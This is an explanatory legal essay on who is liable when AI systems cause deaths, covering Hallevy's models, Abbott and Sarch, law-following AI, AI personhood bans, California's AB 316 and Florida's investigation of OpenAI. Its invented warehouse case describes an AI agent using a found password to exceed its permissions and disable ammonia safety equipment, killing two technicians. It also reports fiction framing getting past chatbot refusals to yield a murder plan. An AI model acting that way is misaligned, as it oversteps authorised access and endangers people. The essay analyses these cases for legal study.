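# Can anyone be held legally responsible when an AI system kills or causes catastrophe?

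## What "AI is not allowed to murder people" could mean as law

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures or kills someone, legal responsibility determines who can go to prison, who has to pay, and whom a court can order to stop. Courts mostly apply rules on homicide, carelessness and defective goods that judges and legislatures developed long before chatbots existed. In the past few years, some legislatures have added statutes that deal with AI by name.

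An AI system usually involves several parties. The developer trains the underlying model, the deployer puts it into a product or service, and the user operates it. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The systems range from chatbots, which answer in text, to AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a company's control software to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. Both kinds made legal news in 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* reports that in January Google and the chatbot company Character.ai agreed to settle a wrongful-death suit over a 14-year-old user's suicide, and that in July OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal security tests.

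Hardly anyone would dispute the rule "AI is not allowed to murder people", but a court cannot apply it without knowing whom it binds. It could bind the person who kills with an AI system's help, the AI system itself, or the company that built the system. The choice matters because an AI system cannot at present stand trial or pay damages.

### Some basic law

Suppose a drunk driver hits a cyclist. Under criminal law, the state can prosecute the driver and may send him to prison if it proves its case beyond reasonable doubt. The cyclist can also sue him under civil law for money to cover her hospital bills. She generally has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not, so she can win even if the prosecution fails.

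The cyclist is suing over a tort, a civil wrong for which an injured person can claim damages. The most common tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A grocer who leaves spilled oil on the floor all afternoon owes damages to a customer who slips on it and breaks a hip, even though he meant no harm.

To convict someone of a serious crime, a prosecutor must usually prove both a guilty act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. A woman who leaves a restaurant in a stranger's coat, believing it to be her own, is not guilty of theft. Guilty states of mind come in grades. If a man drops a brick from a roof and kills a woman below, he acted with intent if he wanted to hit her, and with knowledge if he was practically certain that he would. He was reckless if he saw that people were walking past and dropped it anyway, and criminally negligent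 if he never looked when any sensible person would have. Murder generally requires an intent to kill or something close to it, although in many American states extreme indifference to human life is enough. The lower grades lead to manslaughter or a lesser charge. Calling a death murder therefore implies that someone had a guilty state of mind, and a death without one is not murder, though it may still be a tort.

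All these duties fall on legal persons, meaning human beings and entities, such as companies, that can hold legal duties, be sued and be punished. A bakery company can sign a lease and pay a fine, but if the baker's dog bites customers, they sue the baker because the dog is not a legal person. Companies are at most a partial exception to the rule that the law governs human beings, because, as O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI*, the law regulates companies by regulating the people through whom they act.

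Rules also differ in whether they apply before or after someone is harmed. A health inspector can close a restaurant with a broken refrigerator before anyone has eaten there, but a diner can sue only after getting food poisoning. Most of the public argument about AI law is about this difference.

### Who owes the duty

The simplest reading of the sentence is that murder is already a crime, whatever tool the murderer uses, so the duty falls on the human who kills. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm a16z, made a similar argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank, making a bioweapon and committing a terrorist act are all crimes, and that he knew of no proposed bad use of AI that was still legal. He concluded, "We don't even need new laws". *Why AI may not save the world*, a critical reply by a private-equity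 investor, quotes the passage and answers that people regularly kill despite laws against it.

That answer seems weak, because people break every criminal law and nobody takes this as a reason to do without them. Andreessen's own wording suggests a better objection. He was writing about bad *uses*, and each of his examples involves a human criminal who wants the bad result. He is largely right about those cases. But he did not discuss deaths that no user wanted, and in those cases there may be nobody to convict of murder.

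One could instead read the sentence as a command to the machine, like the rule in Isaac Asimov's science fiction that a robot may not injure a human being. Chesterman (2023), a legal scholar, calls Asimov's laws more a cultural touchstone than a serious proposal and notes that they were never law in the sense of a command that a state enforces. This reading does not describe present law. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling AI systems to follow the law with telling cows or rocks to follow it, because the law imposes duties on persons and an AI system therefore currently has no law to obey or break.

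O'Keefe wants to change that and describes two ways to do it. A legislature could place real legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights, so that "the AI broke the law" would be literally true. Or courts could use a fictive approach, asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. The fictive approach needs no new kind of legal actor, and it probably matches what people mean when they accuse a chatbot of breaking the law. O'Keefe prefers real duties in some settings, mainly because agents may come to do things no human could, such as copying themselves and delegating work to the copies. A judge would then have no human equivalent to reason from. Some newer statutes that name murder already use the fictive test. Neither approach by itself produces a defendant who can go to prison or pay, so a human or a company still has to answer for the result.

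The remaining possibility is a duty on companies to build systems that do not kill. This would address a standing criticism of Asimov's laws, reported by Chesterman, that they put obligations on the technology and not on its makers. In 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a version of this duty in the form of "red lines" for AI systems, as Fortune (2023) reported. If a system crossed one, the authorities would take it off the market at once and fine the developer 10 percent of its annual revenue. The large fine was meant to make companies design systems that "don't do what they're not allowed to do". Under this reading, the ban on killing is a specification, like the requirement that a car's brakes work, and the company is liable when its system fails to meet it.

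Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter law in September 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, their bill would permanently ban AI systems that surpass human intelligence or can subvert commands to shut down, and would pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Prosecutors could act before anyone died, because building the system would itself be the offence. Such a law would differ greatly from murder law, although both would serve the aim of stopping AI from killing people.

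### Covered by existing law, and less regulated than milk

People who say existing law is enough and people who say AI is barely regulated are mostly talking about different kinds of law, though they often seem to contradict each other.

In a piece on proposals to stop American states from passing AI statutes, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that existing general laws can adapt to AI because they address the wrongdoer or the harm, whatever the technology. FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers, has told its members that its ordinary rules apply to their AI tools. Courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Rohit Chopra, then head of the federal consumer-finance regulator, said in 2023 that existing laws had no exemption for AI. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, made the same argument that year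 in a chart that pairs harms with the authorities or laws that already deal with them, such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for biased hiring and copyright law for stolen works.

Neither document gives an example in which somebody dies. Their argument may still apply to killings, since homicide law is very general. But their examples come from finance, hiring and court filings, where a firm or professional already owes a well-defined duty and an existing authority oversees it. It is much less clear that the argument extends to a killing by an AI agent whose operators did not intend it. Les Leopold also thinks prosecutors should use the laws they have, but in Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* he imagines a company that says it had no idea its program would hack another firm. He writes that such a case has a potential loophole because software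 is not a legal person, and he wants legislatures to amend the law wherever it lets people escape responsibility by delegating the act to a machine.

The best-known line on the other side is Casar's, who said when he announced the superintelligence bill that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, compares AI to milk instead. He did so in Euronews' interview *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024) and again in a BBC interview in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* reports that he told the BBC that every carton in the grocery store is subject to safety rules and inspection, and that a washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI is. According to Windows Central, he chose milk because shoppers buy it without worrying, knowing that regulation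 provides a "safety floor".

Both claims can be true. If a dairy poisons its customers, they can sue it, and a prosecutor may be able to charge its managers. A chatbot company is in roughly the same position, which is Cato and NetChoice's point. But inspectors also check the dairy's plant before anyone drinks the milk, and a food truck typically needs a health permit before it serves lunch. Smith and Casar point out that a frontier AI model, one at the leading edge of capability, reaches the public without any comparable check.

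The comparison overstates things a little. The European Union's AI Act regulates systems by their level of risk, and the United States has some rules too. *Zooming In On AI* (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026) describes a California statute, SB 53, in force since January 2026, that requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The statute applies before any harm occurs, but it is much weaker than inspection because the company writes the framework itself and needs nobody's approval to release a model. Smith wants more than this. Capital FM's *AI is less regulated than milk, says Microsoft president* reports that he suggested in the same interview that independent government evaluators should vet new AI technology. Microsoft sells AI, and The Straits Times notes a wider suspicion that executives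 who ask for rules want ones that would preserve their firms' lead. The suspicion may be fair, but it has little bearing on whether the comparison is accurate.

Liability after harm also affects conduct beforehand more than the milk comparison implies. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the prospect of being sued changes what companies build, because investors will not fund products that carry heavy liability. She writes that lawsuits made cars safer and forced disclosures that led to further safety rules, such as those on seat belts. She shares Cato's confidence in general law but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She would keep AI companies fully exposed to tort, consumer and criminal law, let the states continue enforcing their own statutes, and pass additional safety laws.

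Existing practice with other dangerous things seems to support her view. Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, gives the example of tigers in *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King* (2026). He explains that the keeper of a tiger that escapes and mauls someone is strictly liable, so the victim need not prove any fault. Congress has also banned most private ownership of tigers, so that there are fewer to escape. Nobody thinks either rule makes the other unnecessary. The open question for AI is how much each kind of rule can do, and the answer depends heavily on the facts of the death.

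### Two invented cases

Two invented cases supply such facts. The same developer appears in both, a company in California with annual revenue of several billion dollars.

In the misuse case, a man in Ohio has lost a lawsuit against his former business partner. He subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot whose developer is also its deployer. Over eleven days he types some ninety messages about the partner. When he writes that he wants the partner dead, the model refuses to help and gives him the number of a crisis line. He then asks for a murder plan as the plot of a crime novel, keeping the partner's real street, working hours and heart condition, and the model produces one that covers the poison, the time of day and an innocent explanation for the visit. On the eleventh day he carries out the plan and kills the partner, who leaves a wife and two children. Detectives find the whole conversation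 on the man's laptop.

Nobody at the company wanted the partner dead or had heard of either man. But before release, the company's testers had reported that framing a request as fiction got past the model's refusals in about one attempt in twenty-five. Managers released the model with a filter that catches most such conversations. The filter flagged this one on the ninth day, but no employee got to the flag in the review queue until after the death.

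The user is plainly guilty of murder, but the hard question is whether the company is also legally responsible. A well-known American precedent is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, in which a federal appeals court allowed claims to go ahead against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. Willems (2026) stresses in *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice* that the publisher had made an unusual formal concession that it intended to assist murderers and that its book had assisted the killings in question. The ruling established that publishing words is no absolute defence for someone who intentionally helps with a crime, but it did not make dangerous books unlawful in general. Unlike the publisher, the developer in the misuse case did not intend to help, although the help it gave was more personal than any book could provide.

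In the malfunction case, no one commits murder. The deployer is a software firm with eleven employees and few assets beyond a $5 million insurance policy. It sells an energy-saving AI agent that it built on the developer's model. The user, who manages a cold-storage warehouse in California, tells the agent to cut the month's electricity bill by 15 percent without letting the stock warm up. The agent has permission only to change temperature schedules.

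The warehouse cools its rooms with ammonia, which is poisonous. On the fourth night, a small leak keeps triggering the exhaust fans in the machine room, and the fans use a lot of power. The agent searches a shared drive, finds an administrator's password in a maintenance file, logs in to the safety controller and switches off both the fans and the gas detector. Its log records that the fans protect people in the room if ammonia escapes, and that the schedule shows nobody there before eight. Two technicians from an outside contractor arrive at five to repair the leak, and both die.

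The developer knew of similar behaviour, because in 6 of 400 trial runs its agents had used passwords they came across to get round a restriction. It published the figure and advised customers to require human approval for any change to safety equipment. The deployer read the advice but left out the approval step because its customers disliked the constant prompts, and it never told the warehouse manager. Nobody at the three companies had thought about ammonia fans in particular. The Common Dreams opinion piece *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* describes a similar hypothetical case on the scale of a city, in which an AI system hacks the traffic controls and causes fatal crashes.

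Some rules depend on scale. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured in a single incident, as Orzechowski and colleagues set out. The two deaths in the malfunction case are far below that threshold, but if the agent took the same steps at a bigger plant beside a housing estate and the gas killed sixty people, the deaths would exceed it.

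## Why an AI system cannot itself be charged or sued

The AI agent in the malfunction case switched off the fans and the gas detector, and its log records why. If a night watchman had done the same thing, a prosecutor might well charge him over the two deaths, and the technicians' families would probably sue him. They cannot charge or sue the agent. A case against it would fail at several steps, and fixing the problem at one step would not fix the others.

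### Where the case fails

An AI system is not a legal person. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (2024) gives "Whoever kills another person" as the general formula for homicide around the world, and "whoever" does not include software, just as it does not include animals. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2014 New York appeals court ruling that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held legally accountable for what they do. Lawyers sometimes bring a case against a thing, such as a ship or a suitcase of cash, but the court is in effect deciding which people have a claim to it.

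When Swiss police took a program called Random Darknet Shopper into custody in 2015, the law treated this as a seizure of property rather than an arrest. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) describes the program as an art project that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on an online marketplace and had the goods sent to a gallery. The police seized it and its purchases after it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy to the artists.

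Even if a court overlooked the problem of personhood, the prosecutor would have to prove mens rea. Jurors infer a human defendant's state of mind from his behaviour because they know roughly what people are thinking when they act in a certain way. They have no such knowledge of software, and no current legal doctrine provides a substitute. The prosecutor would also have to prove a voluntary act. Criminal law does not treat reflexes and sleepwalking as voluntary because no conscious thought guides them, and it is unclear why a program's output would be any different.

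Even if a court convicted the agent, the judge could not imprison or fine it, because it has no body and no money. The families could not collect damages from it either, since the $5 million insurance policy belongs to the deployer. Abbott and Sarch mention a possible way around this from the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who has argued that American statutes on limited liability companies are loose enough for software to direct a company that has no human members. Even so, the families would be suing the company and could collect only what somebody had put into it.

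### Hallevy's three models

Gabriel Hallevy, a law professor in Israel, does not think these obstacles are insurmountable. His *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) set out three models for dealing with a crime that involves an AI system. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, an article in the Australian barristers' journal *Bar News*, counts his work among the more influential in the field.

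The perpetration-via-another model treats the AI system as the innocent instrument of the person who directs it. If a man sends a small child to put poison in his wife's tea and she dies, he is guilty of murder and the child has committed no crime. Likewise, if a warehouse manager told the agent to gas the technicians and they died, the manager would be guilty of murder and the agent would have committed no crime. A prosecutor hardly needs this model in the misuse case, because the user carried out the killing himself.

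The natural-probable-consequence model covers programmers and users who did not want the crime but should have foreseen it as a likely result of their actions. It borrows from the law on accomplices, under which someone who joins an armed robbery may also be liable for a shooting that follows. In the malfunction case, a prosecutor would ask what the deployer's managers should have expected when they left out the approval step, so the potential defendants are companies and their staff, not the agent.

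Only the direct liability model would charge the AI system itself with a crime. Hallevy treats a crime as a list of external and internal elements, and in his view any entity that satisfies the list is guilty, whether "human, corporate or AI". He relies heavily on the comparison with companies, which also lack bodies and minds but which courts still convict.

In a later restatement, *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles*, Hallevy places all three models "within the current definitions of criminal law". This is plausible for the two models under which a human is prosecuted, but hard to accept for direct liability, under which the AI system itself is. A company could be prosecuted only after the law had made it a legal person, and courts usually find its guilty mind in one of its employees. An AI system is not a legal person and has no employees. Abbott and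 Sarch, who are more sympathetic to punishing AI than most lawyers, write that a state would have to give an AI system legal personality before anyone could charge it.

### Abbott and Sarch on punishing AI

Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, then at the University of Surrey, focus on what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a human did it, but no identifiable person behind it is criminally to blame. In their example, Harvard uses a program to buy class materials for new students. The program learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material on the dark web and has it shipped to student housing, where students die. The programmers took reasonable care and could not have foreseen this, so nobody can be convicted under existing criminal law.

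Abbott and Sarch see two possible benefits in convicting an AI program. The threat of punishment would not deter the software, but its owners would take more care because they would lose income if a court shut it down. A conviction would also publicly condemn what happened to the victims. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan has argued that people injured by robots may need revenge on the robot for psychological satisfaction. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, discuss the public wish to punish AI and the possibility that victims will face a "satisfaction gap" if the law cannot meet that wish. Abbott and Sarch are wary of this argument because a popular punishment is not necessarily just.

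The most obvious objection is that a machine cannot be guilty. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a court could attribute the guilty mind of a developer or user to the system, as it attributes an employee's to a company. They concede that this is little help in a Hard AI Crime, where by definition no developer or user has a guilty mind. A legislature could instead write offences for AI systems that require no guilty mind. Punishing a blameless human is unjust, but they do not think the same is true of software that has no experiences. However, a conviction would then no longer mean that the defendant did something blameworthy, and expressing condemnation was half the reason for wanting a conviction.

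Their most ambitious answer defines intention and knowledge by what a system does. They borrow their test for intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Someone who intends a result watches for signs of failure and adjusts. A driver who means to hit a pedestrian, for example, changes course if she moves out of the way. By this test, the agent in the malfunction case intended to stop the fans, because it looked for a password when its permissions were too narrow. It did not intend the deaths, because there is no sign in its log that it would have tried something else if the technicians had arrived in gas masks.

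The agent also did not know that anyone would die. Abbott and Sarch would look for signs that a system treats a fact as practically certain, such as relying on it in its plans, and this agent's plans relied on the room being empty. Recklessness is harder to rule out, because it requires only awareness of a substantial risk. The agent had recorded what the fans were for, and it let two people's lives depend on a schedule that any urgent repair could upset. That might support a charge of manslaughter, though hardly murder. Abbott and Sarch admit that such an inquiry would need technical experts and could be too difficult or expensive in practice.

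Another objection is that a machine's guilt is always the guilt of some human who was careless. They reply that the law would have to criminalise every lapse of attention to make this true, and that the police would have to search a developer's affairs whenever its software hurt someone. This reply is reasonable for the Harvard program but weaker for the malfunction case, because the deployer read the advice about human approval and ignored it. A prosecutor who could prove that this was criminally negligent would not need to convict the agent.

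Punishing an AI system also hurts innocent people who own or depend on it. Abbott and Sarch reply that imprisoning a parent hurts the children too, and that courts should tailor the penalty. They find it harder to answer the objection that nothing done to a machine counts as punishment. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart defined punishment as involving pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant". The word "normally" may allow for punishing something that doesn't mind the penalty. Anders Breivik, the Norwegian mass murderer, wanted to go to prison, and his sentence was still a punishment. But prison is normally bad for the prisoner, and it is unclear that deletion is bad for a program. Philippa Foot held that things can be good or bad for a plant because of how it functions, and the same could perhaps be true of software. Joel Feinberg, however, denied that anything without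 beliefs and desires has interests in the full sense. As a fallback, Abbott and Sarch suggest that a court might convict a system without punishing it.

Abbott and Sarch ultimately reject criminal liability for AI. They think that the theory can be made coherent, but that adopting it would require radical changes to criminal law and create new problems. People might trust machines too much after seeing courts treat them as responsible. An entity given legal personality for one purpose might also gradually gain other rights, a risk known as "rights creep". Justice Brandeis warned in 1933 that companies could come to dominate the state in this way, and Abbott and Sarch think later rulings on corporate political spending and religious belief proved him right. When the European Parliament raised "electronic personality" for robots in 2017 as one way of settling who pays for damage, more than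 150 experts signed a letter against it.

Abbott and Sarch would rather give each AI system a Responsible Person, who would commit an offence by negligently or recklessly failing to supervise it. For a commercial product, this would by default be the manufacturer or supplier. That default is difficult to apply in the malfunction case, where the developer, a company worth billions, supplied the model and the deployer, a company with eleven employees, supplied the agent. Abbott and Sarch would also consider expanding civil liability, or taxing AI to pay victims, as the United States taxes vaccines to compensate the few people they injure. They were reluctant to hold the Responsible Person criminally liable without fault because, as they wrote in 2019, no high-profile Hard AI Crime had yet occurred.

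### Law-following AI

The proposal for "law-following AI" keeps the idea that machines can break the law but drops the attempt to punish them. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for order them. Interest has grown since their article came out, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 32 authors.

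O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose a new category, the "legal actor", which can take actions that the law treats as its own and owes duties, but need not have any rights. The law already gives infants rights and few duties, but an entity with duties and no rights is much rarer. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the troubling historical example is enslaved people, and they reject it as a model. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical review of the proposal, finds a more useful precedent for legal actors without full personhood in Spanish law.

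O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence for an AI agent's guilty state of mind. A court might presume that the agent knows whatever information it was given during the task. It might also treat the agent's written reasoning like a person's written explanation of their own actions. They warn that this reasoning may not reflect how the system really reached its decision, so the absence of a guilty thought is weak evidence of innocence. Or lawmakers could ignore the mental element and ask whether the agent committed the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm. They suggest marking such an offence with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human crime.

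Suppose California had placed legal duties on AI agents, including duties not to use passwords without permission and to take reasonable care for human life. The agent clearly broke the password rule. Whether it was careless would depend on the information it had. It had information about what the fans were for, but the court would want to find out whether it had also received the gas detector's readings, which would have shown that ammonia was escaping at the time. If it had, the court could find that the agent broke both duties. In practice, that finding would be used against the companies, which under the proposal would have their own duty to build and deploy agents that follow the law.

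Under the fictive approach, the court would imagine a human consultant hired to lower the warehouse's electricity bill. He finds a password in a maintenance file, logs in to the safety controller and turns off the ammonia fans during a leak. He has very probably broken the law on computer access, and a jury could find him criminally negligent over the deaths. The court would conclude that the agent's conduct would have been a crime if a human had done it. Some statute or rule of tort law would then have to determine the consequences for the developer or the deployer. The result is the same as under the actual-duties approach.

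The two approaches can give different results when an agent uses copies of itself. This was the main reason that O'Keefe, who directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, gave for actual duties. Suppose the agent had split the job among forty copies. One found the password and passed it on without knowing what it was for, another was told only to reduce the fans' running time, and a third, which had seen the leak, was working on the lighting. No single copy did what the consultant did, and forty strangers who each did one part of the job might all be innocent. A legislature that wrote duties for agents could treat the copies as a single agent that knows everything any of them knows.

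O'Keefe and colleagues give other reasons for imposing legal duties on AI agents. Nobody blames the knife for a stabbing, they write, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They argue that modern AI systems are closer to that knife than to an ordinary one, because they can already read laws and reason about them to some extent. If agents owed no duties, a company could also replace an employee who must obey the law with software that doesn't have to. Paying damages after the event is also a weak safeguard in government work, where officials and the state are often immune from suit.

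The argument about replacing employees seems sound, but it is not a reason to prefer actual duties to fictive ones, since either would close the gap. The argument from copies is such a reason, although a careful legislature could probably write the same rules about copies into a fictive test. Critics also fear that talk of machines breaking the law will distract from the people who made them. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that calling agents actors makes it clearer that developers are creating actors and sending them out to work. They concede in a footnote that once agents matter economically and legally, there may be a strong temptation to give them rights as well, which is close to the rights creep that worried Abbott and Sarch.

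### Suspending, deleting or retraining a model

People who accept that prison and fines are useless against software sometimes suggest that a court could suspend or delete it instead. Legal scholars have called deletion the "robot death penalty". How well it would work depends on what the court deletes.

A model is a large file of numbers, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once for different customers. The agent at the warehouse was one of these copies, with the deployer's instructions and tools added. Shutting down that copy would achieve almost nothing, because the deployer could start an identical one within minutes. Deleting the deployer's product would protect its other customers, but other companies' agents would still run on the developer's model and have the same tendency to pick up stray passwords.

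An order to withdraw the model everywhere would do much more. It would also take the model away from many people who had done nothing wrong, which is the spillover problem on a large scale. If the developer had published the file for anyone to download, the order would come too late, because copies would be on computers the court could not find or reach. Abbott and Sarch raise a similar worry about systems that run on a blockchain, which a court might have no practical way to switch off.

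Deleting or restricting one model may also leave the same behaviour in its successor. A developer usually starts training the next model before it retires the last one, often with much the same data and methods. If those methods produced an agent that used stray passwords in 6 of 400 trial runs, deleting that agent would not remove the cause. If an order bound only the named model, the company could easily evade it by making a small change and selling the result under a new name. To be of much use, the order would have to cover the behaviour in any model the company releases, which would make it an order to the company.

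Suspension aims only to stop the harm while engineers find out what went wrong. It could work well for a week or a month if it covered every copy. Retraining comes closest to rehabilitation, and Abbott and Sarch prefer reprogramming to destruction because it harms fewer bystanders. But someone would have to test whether the retraining had worked. A fall from 6 in 400 runs to 1 in 400 would be an improvement, but the system would still be dangerous in a building full of ammonia.

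Any deterrent effect of these measures is on the owners. Deleting a model that was very expensive to train amounts to a very large fine, but its size depends on the model's cost, not on how many people the model killed. The fine also shrinks as the model ages, and a company with a replacement almost ready would lose little. An actual fine seems a better deterrent. Some of the victims' relatives might take comfort in knowing that the system was gone, but it is hard to believe they would still feel that way if they learned that its successor was on sale.

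### Laws against AI personhood, and California's AB 316

State legislatures have begun to rule out personhood for AI systems. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states that had introduced or passed such measures by late June 2026. Idaho enacted the first in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

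Several of these measures have little to do with accidents or crime. As *Legal Personhood of Potential People* explains, the Idaho law also denies personhood to nonhuman animals and features of the environment, and Utah's list includes plants and the weather. Representative Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, told a reporter that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* also quotes his concerns about people who want to marry their AI companions.

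Ohio's bill goes further on liability. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from marrying, owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) for the state's Legislative Service Commission. The bill went to a House committee in October 2025 and had hearings that autumn, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025). The bill would change nothing in the misuse case, which takes place in Ohio, because the user is guilty of murder with or without it.

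The Regulatory Review article criticises these laws as premature and too categorical, because they settle the question permanently while research on AI cognition continues. "Permanently" seems too strong, since a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. The laws have a larger effect on proposals to hold AI systems responsible. A law that only bans AI personhood would rule out Hallevy's direct liability model in that state, but it might leave room for O'Keefe's legal actors, which have duties without being persons. Ohio's ban on AI systems bearing liability could exclude them too, depending on how a court read it.

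California has taken a different approach. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars AI's makers and users from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, and it leaves AI's legal status unchanged. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell wrote the law, and her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes her on cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0. Baker Botts, a law firm, writes that some AI developers had attempted this defence before the law abolished it.

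Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not plead "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section covers only civil suits, so it would not affect a prosecution for manslaughter.

It still allows a defendant to raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". According to a machine-generated summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defendants may also present evidence that someone else was partly to blame, known as comparative fault. The California Legislature's analysis shows that senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence would still be allowed.

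In the malfunction case, then, neither the deployer nor the developer can answer the families by saying that the agent acted on its own. But the developer can point out that the deployer ignored its advice on human approval, and both can argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent searching for a password to save electricity. This last argument is close to the one the statute forbids, since a lawyer would only have to call the agent's behaviour unforeseeable instead of calling the agent autonomous. The families' best reply would be the developer's own figure of 6 in 400.

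## Criminal charges against the companies and people behind an AI system

California's AB 316 covers only civil suits, so a prosecutor who wants to charge a company over a killing that involved its AI system must rely on ordinary criminal law. It is unclear how far that law reaches. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is trying to find out through a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University, which he announced on April 21, 2026.

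### The Florida investigation

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two men who worked on the university's Tallahassee campus and wounded six other people. Phoenix Ikner, then a student there, faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder. Prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty.

Uthmeier says that ChatGPT advised Ikner on which gun and ammunition to use, what time to go to campus and where he would find the most people. According to Infobae's *Florida impulsa sanciones penales contra empresas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), prosecutors claim that ChatGPT told him the student union was busiest between 11:30 and 1:30, and that he opened fire during those hours. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that Ikner also asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims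 it takes to get media attention. Nobody has proved these claims in court, although more than 200 AI messages are already in evidence in Ikner's case, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*.

*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) states that under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be considered a principal, as responsible as the person who commits it. For example, a getaway driver is guilty of the bank robbery even though he never leaves the car. Uthmeier concluded that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

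This is the fictive approach again, in which the answer depends on what a human who sent the same messages would have understood. A receptionist who tells a caller when the student union is busiest has done nothing wrong. But if the caller had just asked her which ammunition fits his gun and how many victims it takes to get on the news, a jury might well find that she knew what he was planning. Uthmeier's prosecutors evidently think the chat logs resemble the second call. Even if they are right, OpenAI is not necessarily guilty, because the receptionist's guilt depends on her own state of mind and ChatGPT is not a person they can charge.

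OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal or harmful. In a fuller statement in FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, the company added that after learning of the shooting, it identified an account it believed to be the suspect's and told the police.

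The point about public sources is weaker than it sounds, because a man who buys a kitchen knife for a friend, knowing the friend means to kill someone with it, is an accomplice even though supermarkets sell knives. OpenAI has a better argument in the victims' civil litigation. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

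Uthmeier has admitted he is in "uncharted territory" and does not know whether OpenAI is criminally liable. His office subpoenaed the company's policies and training material from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police. It also demanded organisation charts for three dates and a list of everyone who works on ChatGPT. He said he wanted to learn "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". Schneider notes in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (2026) that Uthmeier was running for election that November, which may partly explain his confident talk of murder charges.

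Uthmeier's office has since extended the investigation to the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, after learning that the main suspect had used ChatGPT. According to court records cited by Infobae, he had asked it three days before the killing how to dispose of a human body. In September Uthmeier promised more subpoenas for the criminal investigation and for the separate civil suit that Florida had filed against OpenAI in June. By early December 2026 the state had apparently neither charged OpenAI nor closed the investigation.

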